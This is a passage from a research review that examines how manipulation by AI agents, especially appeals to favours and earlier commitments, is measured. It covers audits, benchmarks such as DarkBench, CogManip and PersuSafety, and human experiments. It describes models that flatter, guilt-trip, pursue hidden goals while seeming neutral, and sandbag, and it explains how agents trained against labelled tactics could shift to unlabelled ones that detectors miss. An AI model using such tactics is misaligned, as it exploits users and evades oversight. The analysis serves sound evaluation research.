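To study commitment appeals, coders need to know what the user committed to and how firmly. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) developed a way to rate this in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*. They audited 17,930 messages from two studies in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers. Some talked to a GPT-4o agent, and others answered nearly the same questions in a written form. In the larger study, people who had used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

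The audit rated the certainty of users' statements from 1 to 5. A 1 meant mostly hedging, as in "maybe something with art, I really don't know". A 3 was a conditional commitment, and a 5 was a plain statement of intent. Coders judged only the wording and skipped messages that took no position. Two human coders were within one point of each other on 99% of statements. In a test, a language model's ratings differed from the human average by about a third of a point, and the model then rated the whole collection.

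The table compares the agent's instructions in the larger study with its behaviour.

| What the agent was told to do | What it did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | 72% of replies were within the limit |
| Avoid being overly agreeable or automatically validating what users said | It praised, approved or reassured in 52% of its messages |
| Ask gently challenging follow-up questions | It raised a doubt of its own in 1.2% of messages |
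| Have users settle on a goal, an obstacle, a strategy and next steps | It asked for a decision about ten times per user |

The agent was too persistent in following its instruction to get decisions. When users answered a request to decide, they did not choose in 15% of cases, perhaps because they wanted to combine two options. The agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but those commitments averaged 3.82 for certainty, about half a point below other commitments.

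Users who were asked to decide more often also reported more doubt at the end (standardised coefficient 0.25). This was the only one of 32 such tests to survive correction for multiple comparisons. The requests may not have caused the doubt, since the agent asked indecisive people more often. Nepal and colleagues call pressure to decide the best-supported explanation but not a proven cause. The weaker wording after a second request does fit the older finding that commitments hold best when people make them voluntarily.

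The agent opened 75% of the later sessions by recalling the user's previous decision, which looks like what Maya's assistant does in turn 5. But none of this was exploitation, because no company gained from the career plans people chose. A detector based only on references to an earlier yes would wrongly flag most of these sessions, so a coder also has to record what the agent asks for next and who benefits.

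The certainty scale could help check such references. Suppose Maya had answered "I guess so, maybe" when the assistant asked whether she was serious. If the assistant later told her, "You said you were serious," it would overstate her commitment, and its appeal would fail the test of a real agreement. A coder who saw both statements could catch this, but coders in the audit saw each message with only the two before it. That was enough to spot a repeated request but not to check a quotation from the previous day.

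Language models may also be poor at identifying where a promise or an idea came from. The model that labelled most of the audit met the required standard on ten of twelve codes. It failed on the two that depended on whether an idea had come from the user or the agent, so the researchers used a more capable model for those.

### What a low manipulation score leaves out

El-Sayed and colleagues describe mechanisms of persuasion that include 37 features of AI models, from flattery and gaslighting to default options, but neither reciprocity nor commitment is among them. Their list could still cover "I've put a lot of work into this tonight" from Maya's assistant, because it includes guilt under the stimulation of negative emotions. "You did tell me you were serious" has no obvious place on the list. The closest feature is retaining information about the user, which belongs to personalisation,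 the mechanism they rank lowest for risk of harm. They say that the list is only a starting point, but a scoring sheet based on it would also omit reciprocity and commitment.

| Scheme | What coders label | Norms included | How the scheme covers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | No fixed unit, since this is a list of mechanisms | Neither | Guilt appears under negative emotions |
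| Wang and colleagues | Single sentences | Commitment only | A foot-in-the-door label, whose examples contain no second request |
| Petrova and colleagues | Messages, with up to five earlier turns as context | Both | Separate labels for reciprocity, commitment and consistency, and foot-in-the-door |
| Contro and colleagues | Whole conversations | Reciprocity only | A label for reciprocity pressure |
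| Nepal and colleagues | Messages, with the two before them as context | Commitment only | Codes for requests to decide and for the user's certainty, but not for later appeals to a decision |

A missing label can make an agent seem less manipulative than it is. Suppose an agent uses guilt trips in 10 of every 100 sales conversations and appeals to the user's earlier promises in another 30. A labelling scheme that covers guilt trips but not appeals to promises would give it a manipulation rate of 10%. If the company then trained the agent until guilt trips fell to 1 in 100, the measured rate would fall to 1%, even if appeals to promises had risen to 40 in 100. If training rewards sales and penalises only labelled tactics, the agent may shift towards unlabelled ones without anyone intending it.

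Adding the missing label solves only part of the problem. With the recall that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved, a classifier would detect about 4 of every 10 conversations in which an agent used reciprocity pressure. Researchers can correct for such errors if they have measured them, but not if the label means something other than its name suggests, as foot-in-the-door apparently does in PersuasionForGood.

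A general label for manipulation, like the one in ChatbotManip, can catch tactics that nobody thought to list. Annotators also agreed on it more than on any single tactic, with an alpha of 0.61. But they have to notice that something is wrong, and a polite reminder of what Maya said earlier may not strike them as manipulative. The label also doesn't tell a developer which behaviour to change.

The table does not classify DarkBench, PUPPET, Google DeepMind's set of eight manipulative cues or *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in multi-turn conversations. A low score on any of these is evidence about reciprocity or commitment only if the labels cover that norm and the coders or LLM judges see enough of the conversation to apply them.

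## Benchmarks with fixed prompts and simulated users

Counting tactics in transcripts measures an agent's propensity to use them only if the conditions that produced the transcripts are known. In a benchmark, researchers fix those conditions by writing a set of inputs and giving the same inputs to several models. People or an LLM judge then label the outputs. The share of a model's outputs with a given label is its propensity for that behaviour under those inputs.

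In the simplest benchmarks, the agent gets one prompt and gives one reply. To test Maya's assistant this way, a researcher could send "My application letter is finished, thank you so much" and check whether the reply mentions the interview course. The test is inexpensive to run and easy to repeat. But with only one reply, the agent can't make a smaller offer after a refusal or quote something the user said earlier.

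In the other kind of benchmark, a second language model plays Maya, working from a description of her and answering each of the agent's messages. The agent can then carry out a whole tactic over several messages, but the results also depend on how the simulated user behaves.

### One prompt, one answer

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, which uses single prompts to look for dark patterns, a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. They defined six categories, wrote prompts by hand to provoke each one, had language models generate more in the same style, and reviewed the results. They then gave each of the 660 prompts once to each of 14 models. The models date from 2022 to mid-2024, several generations behind those in use in late 2026.

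The category closest to the two norms is user retention, which means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. In one prompt, a user says the chatbot seems friendly and asks it to talk every day. Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted to, while Claude 3 Opus replied that it enjoyed such conversations but couldn't commit to daily ones. Anthropomorphization, or answering as if the chatbot were a person, is also relevant because it could make the chatbot's claims of effort more believable. So is brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products, because it can show whose interest an answer serves.

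Three LLM judges labelled every answer. The table shows how often each judge found the three patterns, averaged over the 14 models.

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| User retention | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Anthropomorphization | 18% | 40% | 35% |
| Brand bias | 15% | 19% | 29% |

The paper's headline rates match those from GPT-4o as judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both a judge and one of the models under test, and the judges' results for its answers differed sharply. GPT-4o found user retention in 41% of them and Gemini in 42%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it in only 12%. Claude probably applied a stricter standard rather than favouring itself, because its rates were about as far below GPT-4o's for the other models. Taken together, the measures of agreement that Kran and colleagues report between the judges and three human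 coders imply that the humans applied the label to about two-thirds of the answers, a rate between Claude's and GPT-4o's.

Even the human figure is weak evidence of exploitation. The user retention prompts come from users who are asking for friendship or emotional support, and the agent doesn't ask them for anything. A warm reply to a lonely person may be what they wanted. The label therefore captures a possible first step towards exploitation. The experiments on liking found that people are more willing to grant large requests from someone they like, so friendliness could make a later sales offer harder to refuse. A benchmark with one reply per conversation can't test this because it ends before any later offer.

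Kran and colleagues also left out confirmshaming, in which a website words the "no" option to make people feel bad about choosing it. They thought chatbots rarely did anything like this, but added that it might be common in models built to sell subscriptions. Maya's assistant is in a similar position when it offers the course. A prompt in which the user turns down a paid upgrade would be easy to add and would come closer to testing either norm than any of the friendship prompts.

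### A larger version with different rates

*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extends the benchmark to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. They tested nearly 40 models, the newest from mid-2025. A majority vote of three LLM judges decided each label, and human experts checked about 23% of the dataset. User retention was by far the most common pattern, at 72.4% in Chinese and 75.2% in English. Across models, the English user retention rate ranged from 36% for GPT-4o and Baichuan4-Turbo to 96% for one version of Qwen3-235B.

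The averages for user retention look stable between DarkBench and DarkBench+, but the results for individual models do not. GPT-4o's rate was 84% in DarkBench, according to the GPT-4o judge, and less than half that in DarkBench+. Anthropomorphization fell from 35% in DarkBench to 2.1% in the English half of DarkBench+. Newer models may account for some of the drop in anthropomorphization, but they can't account for all of the drop in GPT-4o's user retention rate. The prompts, judges and possibly the version of GPT-4o had also changed. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one benchmark, but they are not reliable estimates of how often a model behaves this way in general.

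One of the new categories, asymmetry abuse, is closer to the definition of exploitation used here. It covers answers that take advantage of a user's admitted lack of knowledge to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. The average rate was 17.8%. These answers bypass the user's judgement for someone else's benefit, but they don't rely on a favour or a promise to do so.

### Four turns with a hidden goal

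*CogManip*, a benchmark from June 2026, uses a simulated user. Its creators generated most of its 1,000 scenarios with Gemini 3.1 Pro and screened them by hand. Each scenario describes a person with a dilemma, such as whether to buy last year's smartwatch or the new one. GPT-4o played the person, and 13 models played the assistant, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each dialogue had four turns, with one message from each side per turn. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored the dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

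None of the 15 is an appeal to a favour or a promise as such, but three come close.

| Strategy | What the judge looks for | Average score | Correlation with user's resistance | Change in resistance per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | The assistant presents itself as the best or only source of help, or holds back a concrete answer for two turns or more | Between 2 and 3 | −0.73 | −0.03 |
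| Emotional Blackmail | It uses guilt or moral pressure, for example by implying that a refusal would hurt the user's family or waste a team's work | Below 1 | −0.81 | −0.06 |
| Feint and Bait | It gives way on a minor point to win goodwill, then returns to its main aim | Below 1 | −0.65 | −0.12 |

Feint and Bait resembles the concession in the door-in-the-face technique, although it doesn't require the user to have refused anything. Emotional Blackmail would cover statements such as "after all the work I've put into this", but also many threats that have nothing to do with reciprocity. Dependency appeals to neither norm, but it matters because of Gouldner's point about power, since a user who believes that nobody else can help is poorly placed to refuse a request.

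The scores are hard to interpret as a natural tendency because every model received a hidden goal, a description of the user's weaknesses, and an instruction never to mention the goal. Two of the three most common strategies, Tactical Deception and Strategic Sandbagging, consist largely of pursuing a hidden goal while seeming aligned with the user or neutral, so a model that followed its instructions would score points on both. The judge's instructions also pushed scores upward because they allowed one extra sentence of empathy to count as manipulation and discouraged giving zeros lightly.

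The low averages for Emotional Blackmail and Feint and Bait are more informative than the high averages elsewhere. The models rarely used guilt or false concessions strongly, even though they had a hidden goal and a list of weaknesses, and the judge was looking for faults.

The most useful result comes from rerunning the scenarios on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 with two different additions to the prompt. One told the model to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first. The other told it to push for a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option or making the user more dependent. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the autonomy instruction lowered Dependency by 1.41 points and Emotional Blackmail by 1.03, while the pressure instruction raised them by 0.70 and 0.36. Feint and Bait fell slightly under both. The simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed with either instruction. The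 scenarios and the judge stayed the same, so the judge's general strictness can't explain these differences. They suggest that a company's instructions can alter how much an agent relies on guilt, at least for some models.

### A correlation of −0.89

*CogManip* also measures the simulated user's resistance. The judge scores each dialogue from 0, meaning that the user gave in completely, to 1, meaning that they kept their independent judgement. This score has a correlation of about −0.89 with the total manipulation score, which the paper takes to mean that stronger manipulation has a greater impact on the user. If that were true of people, it would be very strong evidence of efficacy by the standards of this field.

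The correlation between manipulation and wavering partly measures how well GPT-4o followed its prompt. The prompt told GPT-4o, as the simulated user, to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% whenever the assistant targeted the person's weaknesses, so more manipulation would produce more wavering even if no real person would have been moved.

The two scores aren't independent either. The same judge produced both in one output, listing the manipulative strategies before rating the user's resistance. A judge that has just listed six strategies may be biased toward a low resistance score. This can't be the whole explanation, because Strategic Sandbagging correlated positively with resistance (0.34). Using one judge to read only the user's messages and another to read only the assistant's would still have been a simple precaution.

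The relationship may also be weaker than the correlation suggests. The correlation uses 65 points, one for each of the 13 models in each of five types of scenario, and each point is an average over 200 dialogues. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual conversations, so a factor that predicts little about any one user can still correlate strongly with the averages. Each model also supplies five of the points, so the points are not independent.

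Finally, the judge's manipulation scores match human opinion only moderately. Fourteen annotators rated 1,680 of the dialogues, and after adjustment for each person's scoring habits, their scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's. The paper calls this strong evidence of consistency because the p-value is tiny. But with 1,680 dialogues, even a weak relationship would have a tiny p-value, and a correlation of 0.459 means the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variance. The comparison also doesn't cover the resistance scores. The −0.89 is best treated as a property of the simulation, not an estimate of how susceptible people are.

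### Guilt, refusals and repeated requests

The PersuSafety benchmark, from *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from DarkBench+), allows longer conversations. It also makes requests easier to find, because the persuading model marks each one explicitly. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, marks each acceptance or refusal, and after a refusal the persuader can try again, for up to 15 turns. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 played the persuader, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their use of 15 unethical strategies from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

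The result closest to the norms of reciprocity and commitment concerns guilt-tripping in 100 tasks with ethically neutral goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average guilt-tripping score was 0.70 when it didn't know the user's weaknesses and 1.28 when the researchers told it what they were. This is a plausible warning about agents that remember their users over months, because they will learn those weaknesses without being told. But guilt-tripping doesn't require a favour or a promise, and the scores don't measure how often it involved either.

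Liu and colleagues also varied the persuader's incentives on the neutral tasks, using GPT-4o. Telling the model that it would benefit from success barely changed the average score for unethical strategies, at 0.25 against 0.24. Pressure, such as a deadline or a penalty for failure, raised the score to 0.29. Both differences are small on a scale that runs to 2, but if the pattern holds for newer models, a sales target may matter more than the fact that the company profits.

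Refusals complicate comparisons between models because Liu and colleagues scored strategies only in the tasks a model accepted. A model that refused most tasks was therefore scored on a different set from one that accepted nearly all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the 472 tasks with harmful goals but used unethical strategies heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues see this as a mismatch between refusing harmful tasks and behaving ethically in those it accepts. They may be right, but a fairer comparison between models would use only the tasks that every model accepted.

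PersuSafety's format would suit a study of door-in-the-face well because its transcripts mark each refusal and the request that follows. Researchers would only need to check whether the later request was smaller. The published results don't report how often that happened.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) uses the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to measure whether a model tries to persuade at all. A simulated persuader talks with a simulated persuadee about topics ranging from conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts, and an automated evaluator records any attempts to persuade. Honest arguments and guilt trips both count as attempts, so APE can't detect whether a model appealed to reciprocity or commitment. Scoring attempts is still the right way to measure propensity, because an agent that tells Maya she owes it something has tried to exploit her whether or not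 she buys the course. An evaluator can also score the attempt without relying on the simulated Maya's decision being realistic.

### Can a language model stand in for the user?

Researchers can test a simulated user by running it through an experiment with known human results. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Freedman and Fraser's first foot-in-the-door experiment, in which callers asked housewives to let a team classify their household products. The researchers simulated 36 housewives with Llama 3 70B. Some versions used a standard design with memory, planning and reflection. Others added modules for emotions, imagining past and future scenes, or thinking about one's own character.

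| Participants | Agreed after answering the small survey | Agreed with no earlier contact | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housewives in 1966 | 52.8% | 22.2% | 30.6 |
| Standard simulated agent | 8.3% | 2.8% | 5.5 |
| With emotions | 5.6% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| With imagined scenes | 27.8% | 5.6% | 22.2 |
| With self-reflection | 33.3% | 8.8% | 24.5 |
| With all of these | 55.6% | 5.6% | 50.0 |

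The foot-in-the-door effect is the difference between the groups, which is 50 points for the full version, about 31 for the housewives, and under 6 for the standard agent. Dong and colleagues describe the full version as very close to the human result, but that is true only for the group that had answered the survey. All five simulations ran on the same language model, so a researcher could get almost any effect, from negligible to very large, by choosing the design.

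Matching the 1966 figures wouldn't show that a simulated user responds as people do. Later experiments on people found much smaller effects, or none, so a simulated user that reproduced the original result would probably be easier to influence than people are today. The experiment is also so famous that Llama 3's training data almost certainly includes descriptions of it, and the model could give the expected answer from those descriptions without simulating anyone's decision.

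The researchers then simulated the door-in-the-face tactic. They first asked the 36 agents to admit two people for an hour, repeated this ten times, and kept the 29 agents that refused every time. They then asked these agents to admit six people for two hours and, after a refusal, repeated the smaller request. Of the 29 agents, 17 agreed. If the other seven agents would have answered the same way with or without the large request, compliance in the whole group rose by 17 out of 36, or 47 percentage points. The pooled estimate for people is about 14 percentage points, but the study had no human comparison for this version of the request. It also had no group of agents that heard the smaller request again without the large one, so the tactic may account for only part of the rise.

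Some of the agents reported guilt over the first refusal, and others reported gratitude for the concession. Guilt and gratitude are two of the explanations psychologists have debated for decades. These reports should not count as evidence for either, because a language model can repeat explanations from its training data.

Simulated users in benchmarks are usually simpler than any of these agents. *CogManip* gave GPT-4o, which played the user, a short profile and a few rules of behaviour. Such a user might hardly respond to commitment, like the standard agent in the table, but GPT-4o is a different model and was told to waver. It could be more or less susceptible than people are, and nobody can tell which without a human comparison.

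Simulated users may be adequate if a benchmark only needs to rank agents correctly. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. They repeated part of two tests with a different language model as the simulated user, and the rankings stayed similar (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83), which gives some support for this view. But in a test about eating less meat, the rankings from two personas played by the same language model were almost unrelated (correlation of −0.30). Some of that disagreement may be noise, because each persuader had only 40 conversations with each persona. The result still suggests that the choice of simulated user could change which agent a benchmark favours.

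Simulated users also affect the measurement of propensity, because many tactics can continue only after a particular response. Suppose an agent follows 40% of refusals with a smaller offer. If the simulated user refuses 90 of every 100 first offers, a coder will find 36 possible door-in-the-face sequences. If it refuses only 30, the coder will find 12, though the agent is the same. Dividing by the number of refusals gives 40% in both cases. A benchmark for these tactics should therefore report how often the agent had an opportunity to use each one.

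### What a score can support

A model's score on one test also does little to predict its score on another. Across the eight tests that gave reliable rankings, Dementaviciute and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would mean that the tests put the models in the same order. The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), but the three tests of manipulation showed almost no agreement (0.03). They also cite Zaman and colleagues, who tested six models in six manipulation settings, found an average correlation of 0.055 between the rankings, and concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate.

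One reason is that a score mixes ability with willingness. In one of the manipulation tests, models had to argue for false claims. GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. In the paragraphs where it argued as asked, it convinced the simulated user 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across models, so its low overall score did not reflect inability. The researchers also told the model to persuade in all nine tests. The scores therefore don't measure a third quantity, how often a model persuades without being asked, which matters most for Maya because she asked only for help with a letter.

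Existing benchmarks support fairly narrow conclusions about reciprocity and commitment. They can show that a model is capable of a behaviour under stated instructions, as PersuSafety does for guilt-tripping. They can also compare two versions of an agent on identical inputs, so a developer can check whether a new system prompt has made the agent's behaviour worse. None of them reports how often agents appeal to past favours or earlier promises.

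### Why four turns may be too few

Some of the tactics would fit into four turns, since an agent needs only two messages for a door-in-the-face or a low-ball. But in *CogManip* the user opens with a dilemma, and the assistant has to deal with it before any request of its own would make sense. That leaves few turns for the assistant to do the user a favour and let some time pass before mentioning it.

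The timing of the strategies in *CogManip* suggests the same thing. Dependency and Emotional Blackmail appeared mainly in the later turns, so they were most common just as the dialogues ended. Because the benchmark stops there, it can't show whether they would have become even more common or levelled off in the next four turns.

Commitment is harder to test because a delay between requests can reverse its effect. Chartrand and colleagues found that a second request backfired when it came immediately but worked when it came two days later. A four-turn dialogue can include only the immediate request, while an agent with a memory could wait the two days.

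Adding turns would help only up to a point. Liu and colleagues set their limit at 15 because most messages after that became repetitive and had little to do with persuasion. Longer conversations also wouldn't show how an agent uses earlier sessions. The career agent described earlier usually began a new session by recalling the user's last decision, but every agent in these benchmarks would score zero for that behaviour because each simulated user meets the agent only once.

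## Controlled studies of language models influencing people

A benchmark with a simulated user can count an agent's attempts to influence someone, but testing whether the attempts work requires real people and a control group. Several teams have run such experiments, in which people rate their beliefs or preferences before and after talking to a language model that has its own goal. Unlike the scripted chatbots described earlier, these models write their own messages and choose when to use a tactic. The conversations are therefore more realistic, but it is much harder to tell what in them changed people's minds.

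### Gemini 3 Pro in three countries

The largest project comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the public policy experiments, people considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one gentler.

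Participants gave a rating, learned more about the topic and then gave a second rating. About a third learned from flip cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. Under "explicit steering", its instructions also told it to use manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", the instructions didn't mention the cues and told the model not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

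The eight cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises by the agent, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, raising doubts about the user's surroundings, and raising doubts about the user's own perception. None of them is an appeal to reciprocity or to the user's earlier commitments. If Maya's assistant complained about all the work it had done for her, a coder might count that as guilt, but none of the eight labels would clearly apply if it quoted her own words back to her.

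After the second rating, people received two requests, one for an action in principle, such as signing a petition, and one involving part of their bonus payment. The table shows the results as percentages calculated from the published counts. "Switched" means that a person moved from the other side to the one that the model or the cards promoted.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
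|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated from the bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
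| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, talking to the model changed more minds than the cards did. Its effect on behaviour was smaller: only the differences for petitions and for staking the bonus were statistically significant, and both were under 11 percentage points. The petition figures count only petitions for the promoted side, so some of the extra signatures may reflect the larger number of people who ended up on that side. Staking the bonus shows confidence in one's own investment plan, which isn't quite the same as doing what the model promoted.

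The cards are also a weak control for this subject. A conversation differs from a card in length, detail and whether people can ask questions, so the gap between their results reflects the combined effect of these differences. Comparing the two kinds of steering comes closer to measuring what manipulative cues add.

### Could an earlier yes have raised the later ones?

In the policy experiments, people first said whether they would sign a petition. Those who agreed were asked whether they felt strongly enough to write a short statement of support, and a request for a donation followed. This closely resembles a foot-in-the-door sequence, with a written commitment in the middle. In the website experiment described earlier, visitors who were first asked to sign a petition were about three times as likely to donate.

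Signing may therefore have made some people more willing to give money. This is an inference from the order of the tasks, since Akbulut and colleagues did not test it. The sequence could also have made them less willing, as an immediate second request did in the experiment by Chartrand and colleagues.

The card group went through the same sequence, so the sequence alone can't explain a difference between the groups, but it could have enlarged one. Explicit steering produced about 7 more signatures per 100 people than the cards did. If signing the petition raised a person's chance of donating by 10 percentage points, those extra signatures would lead to about 0.7 extra donations per 100 people. The observed difference was 2.6 donations per 100 people and was not statistically significant, so commitment to the petition might explain about a quarter of the difference or none of it.

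The finance experiments followed a different sequence, in which people locked in an investment plan, were offered professional advice, and only then learned that they could stake real money on the plan. People who have just declared a plan final have some reason to back it, regardless of what the model said. For the health experiments, the paper describes the paid trial before the offer of advice, so the larger request may have come first. A group that received only the request for money would show how much the order matters.

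The agent argued for a policy, a fund or a supplement but did not itself request the signature or the money. Those requests appeared afterwards on the study's own pages. Any sense of obligation to the agent would have had to carry over to a different requester, so the design is a poor test of reciprocity.

Differences between countries are another reason to keep compliance separate from belief. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than the others to agree to the requests but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. These comparisons pool the card group with the two AI groups, so they probably reflect how people in each country respond to such requests in general, rather than how susceptible they are to AI.

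### More than three times the cues, about the same effect

An LLM judge checked every message the model sent in the policy experiments for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. If cues occurred independently, a conversation with five responses would contain at least one cue 84% of the time under explicit steering and 37% of the time under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning an out-group and appeals to guilt.

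Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is about −3 to +10 percentage points for switching and about −2 to +5 for petitions. The additional cues could therefore have had a modest effect, but a smaller one than the difference in their frequency might suggest.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy. The policy results support this, but the other two domains provide less evidence because the judge did not count manipulative cues there. In health, explicit steering led to clearly more switching than non-explicit steering (55% against 41%). Manipulative cues may have caused that difference, or the instructions may have made the model more engaging in other ways. Participants rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable and helpful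 in health, but the ratings were almost the same in policy.

Some individual cues were associated with more belief change and others with less. Appeals to guilt, the cue closest to "after all the work I've put in", were associated with less. Guilt may put people off, or the model may use it more when someone is already resisting. The data can't separate these explanations because the individual cues were not randomly assigned.

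The results in policy may have been similar because participants were persuaded mostly by information. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the amount of factual information in a model's responses was one of the main influences on how persuasive it was. A model that argues from facts can change someone's mind without using guilt, though it can still mislead them by choosing only facts that favour one side.

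### How far to trust the cue rates

On clear examples, the LLM judge had an accuracy of 0.948, a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938 against labels from outside experts. Akbulut and colleagues then tested it on a harder set, made up mostly of borderline messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Its accuracy fell to 0.573 and its precision to 0.699, so about three in ten of its flags disagreed with the human labels.

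On a small sample of these harder cases, experts agreed more with the judge than with ordinary annotators (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 against −0.05). The researchers take this as a sign that the judge had learned a more stable idea of manipulation, but 0.15 is still close to chance. The 8.8% is probably less reliable than the 30.3%, because a model not told to use the cues is likely to produce more borderline cases.

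The researchers also generated conversations in which a language model played the participant. Cue rates were more than twice as high as with real participants, at 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Simulated participants behave differently from real ones, and the researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the result. The conditions still ranked in the same order, so simulated users seem suited to comparing two versions of an agent, but not to forecasting rates for real customers.

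In a third condition of the simulated conversations, the model was instructed only to help the person decide. The judge found cues in 1.9% of those responses. This is the closest figure to what Maya might encounter in an assistant with nothing to sell, although the judge was not checking for appeals to favours or promises.

### PUPPET and the detectors

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied everyday requests for advice. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Before and after the conversation, each person rated a statement related to their request from 0 to 100. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing might rate the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

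Four of the six experimental conditions gave the model a hidden incentive, which was harmful in two and prosocial in two. The other two conditions used a neutral assistant. Some versions also drew on a profile of the user. People's ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting movement in either direction. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the hidden incentive was harmful.

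PUPPET's list of 17 tactics includes guilt, flattery and foot-in-the-door, but not reciprocity. It defines foot-in-the-door as making a small commitment look reasonable next to an extreme one, for example by calling a full programme a big step and then suggesting a free trial. This differs from the usual technique because the user hasn't agreed to anything beforehand. It looks more like door-in-the-face, except that the user hasn't refused anything either. It is closest to the control condition that presented both options together in Cialdini's first zoo experiment, which worked only half as well as the door-in-the-face sequence.

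PersuasionForGood had a similar problem with its foot-in-the-door label. Neither dataset's label requires the person to have agreed to an earlier request, and a researcher who combined the datasets would be grouping different things under the same name.

At each turn, the system offered the model one randomly chosen tactic from each of three families, and the model could use one or none. Foot-in-the-door is one of four tactics in its family, so it would be offered in about a quarter of turns if each tactic were equally likely. This isn't an experiment on foot-in-the-door, because the model chose whether to use the tactics it was offered, most conversations probably mixed several tactics, and the analysis compares whole conversations rather than single tactics.

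People also found it difficult to identify the tactics. Two trained annotators labelled 98 turns and chose the same tactic for 55% of them (alpha of 0.47). They agreed much more on how strongly the agent pursued its hidden incentive (alpha of 0.80), though they rated only 17 conversations. Annotators may therefore agree more on whose interest a request serves, which is one of the four questions for recognising exploitation, than on which tactic an agent used. However, the researchers had written these agents' incentives, and an ordinary product's incentives may be less obvious.

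Shen and colleagues then scored every conversation with existing tools for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a general persuasiveness rating from PersuSafety, had a correlation of 0.137, which is still weak. With more than a thousand conversations, a moderate correlation would have been easy to detect.

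Manipulation may still have had an effect. The outcome was the size of the change in either direction, so a neutral conversation that gave someone good reasons to change their mind counted as much as a manipulative one. A detector could therefore correctly identify manipulative conversations and still fail to predict this outcome. The comparison between groups, which found doubled odds, is better evidence about hidden incentives.

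When Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict the final rating directly, the predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The models had the user's replies and starting rating as well as the agent's messages. The starting rating helps because someone who starts near 0 can move far in only one direction. The predictions therefore show that a transcript contains clues about whether a person is changing their mind, but not that the clues lie in the agent's tactics.

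### A hidden goal with and without a list of tactics

An earlier experiment tested more directly whether manipulation strategies add to the effect of a hidden goal. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular bad option. The third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation strategies.

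Each participant worked through three hypothetical situations. Some were about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options, talked to the agent for about ten turns, and then rated them again.

For purchases, 61.4% of decisions moved to a harmful option when the agent had only the hidden goal, 59.6% when it also had the list of strategies, and 28.3% when it was neutral. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8% for the neutral agent.) For emotional problems, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order. The hidden goal raised the rates in both areas, and the list seemed to add nothing.

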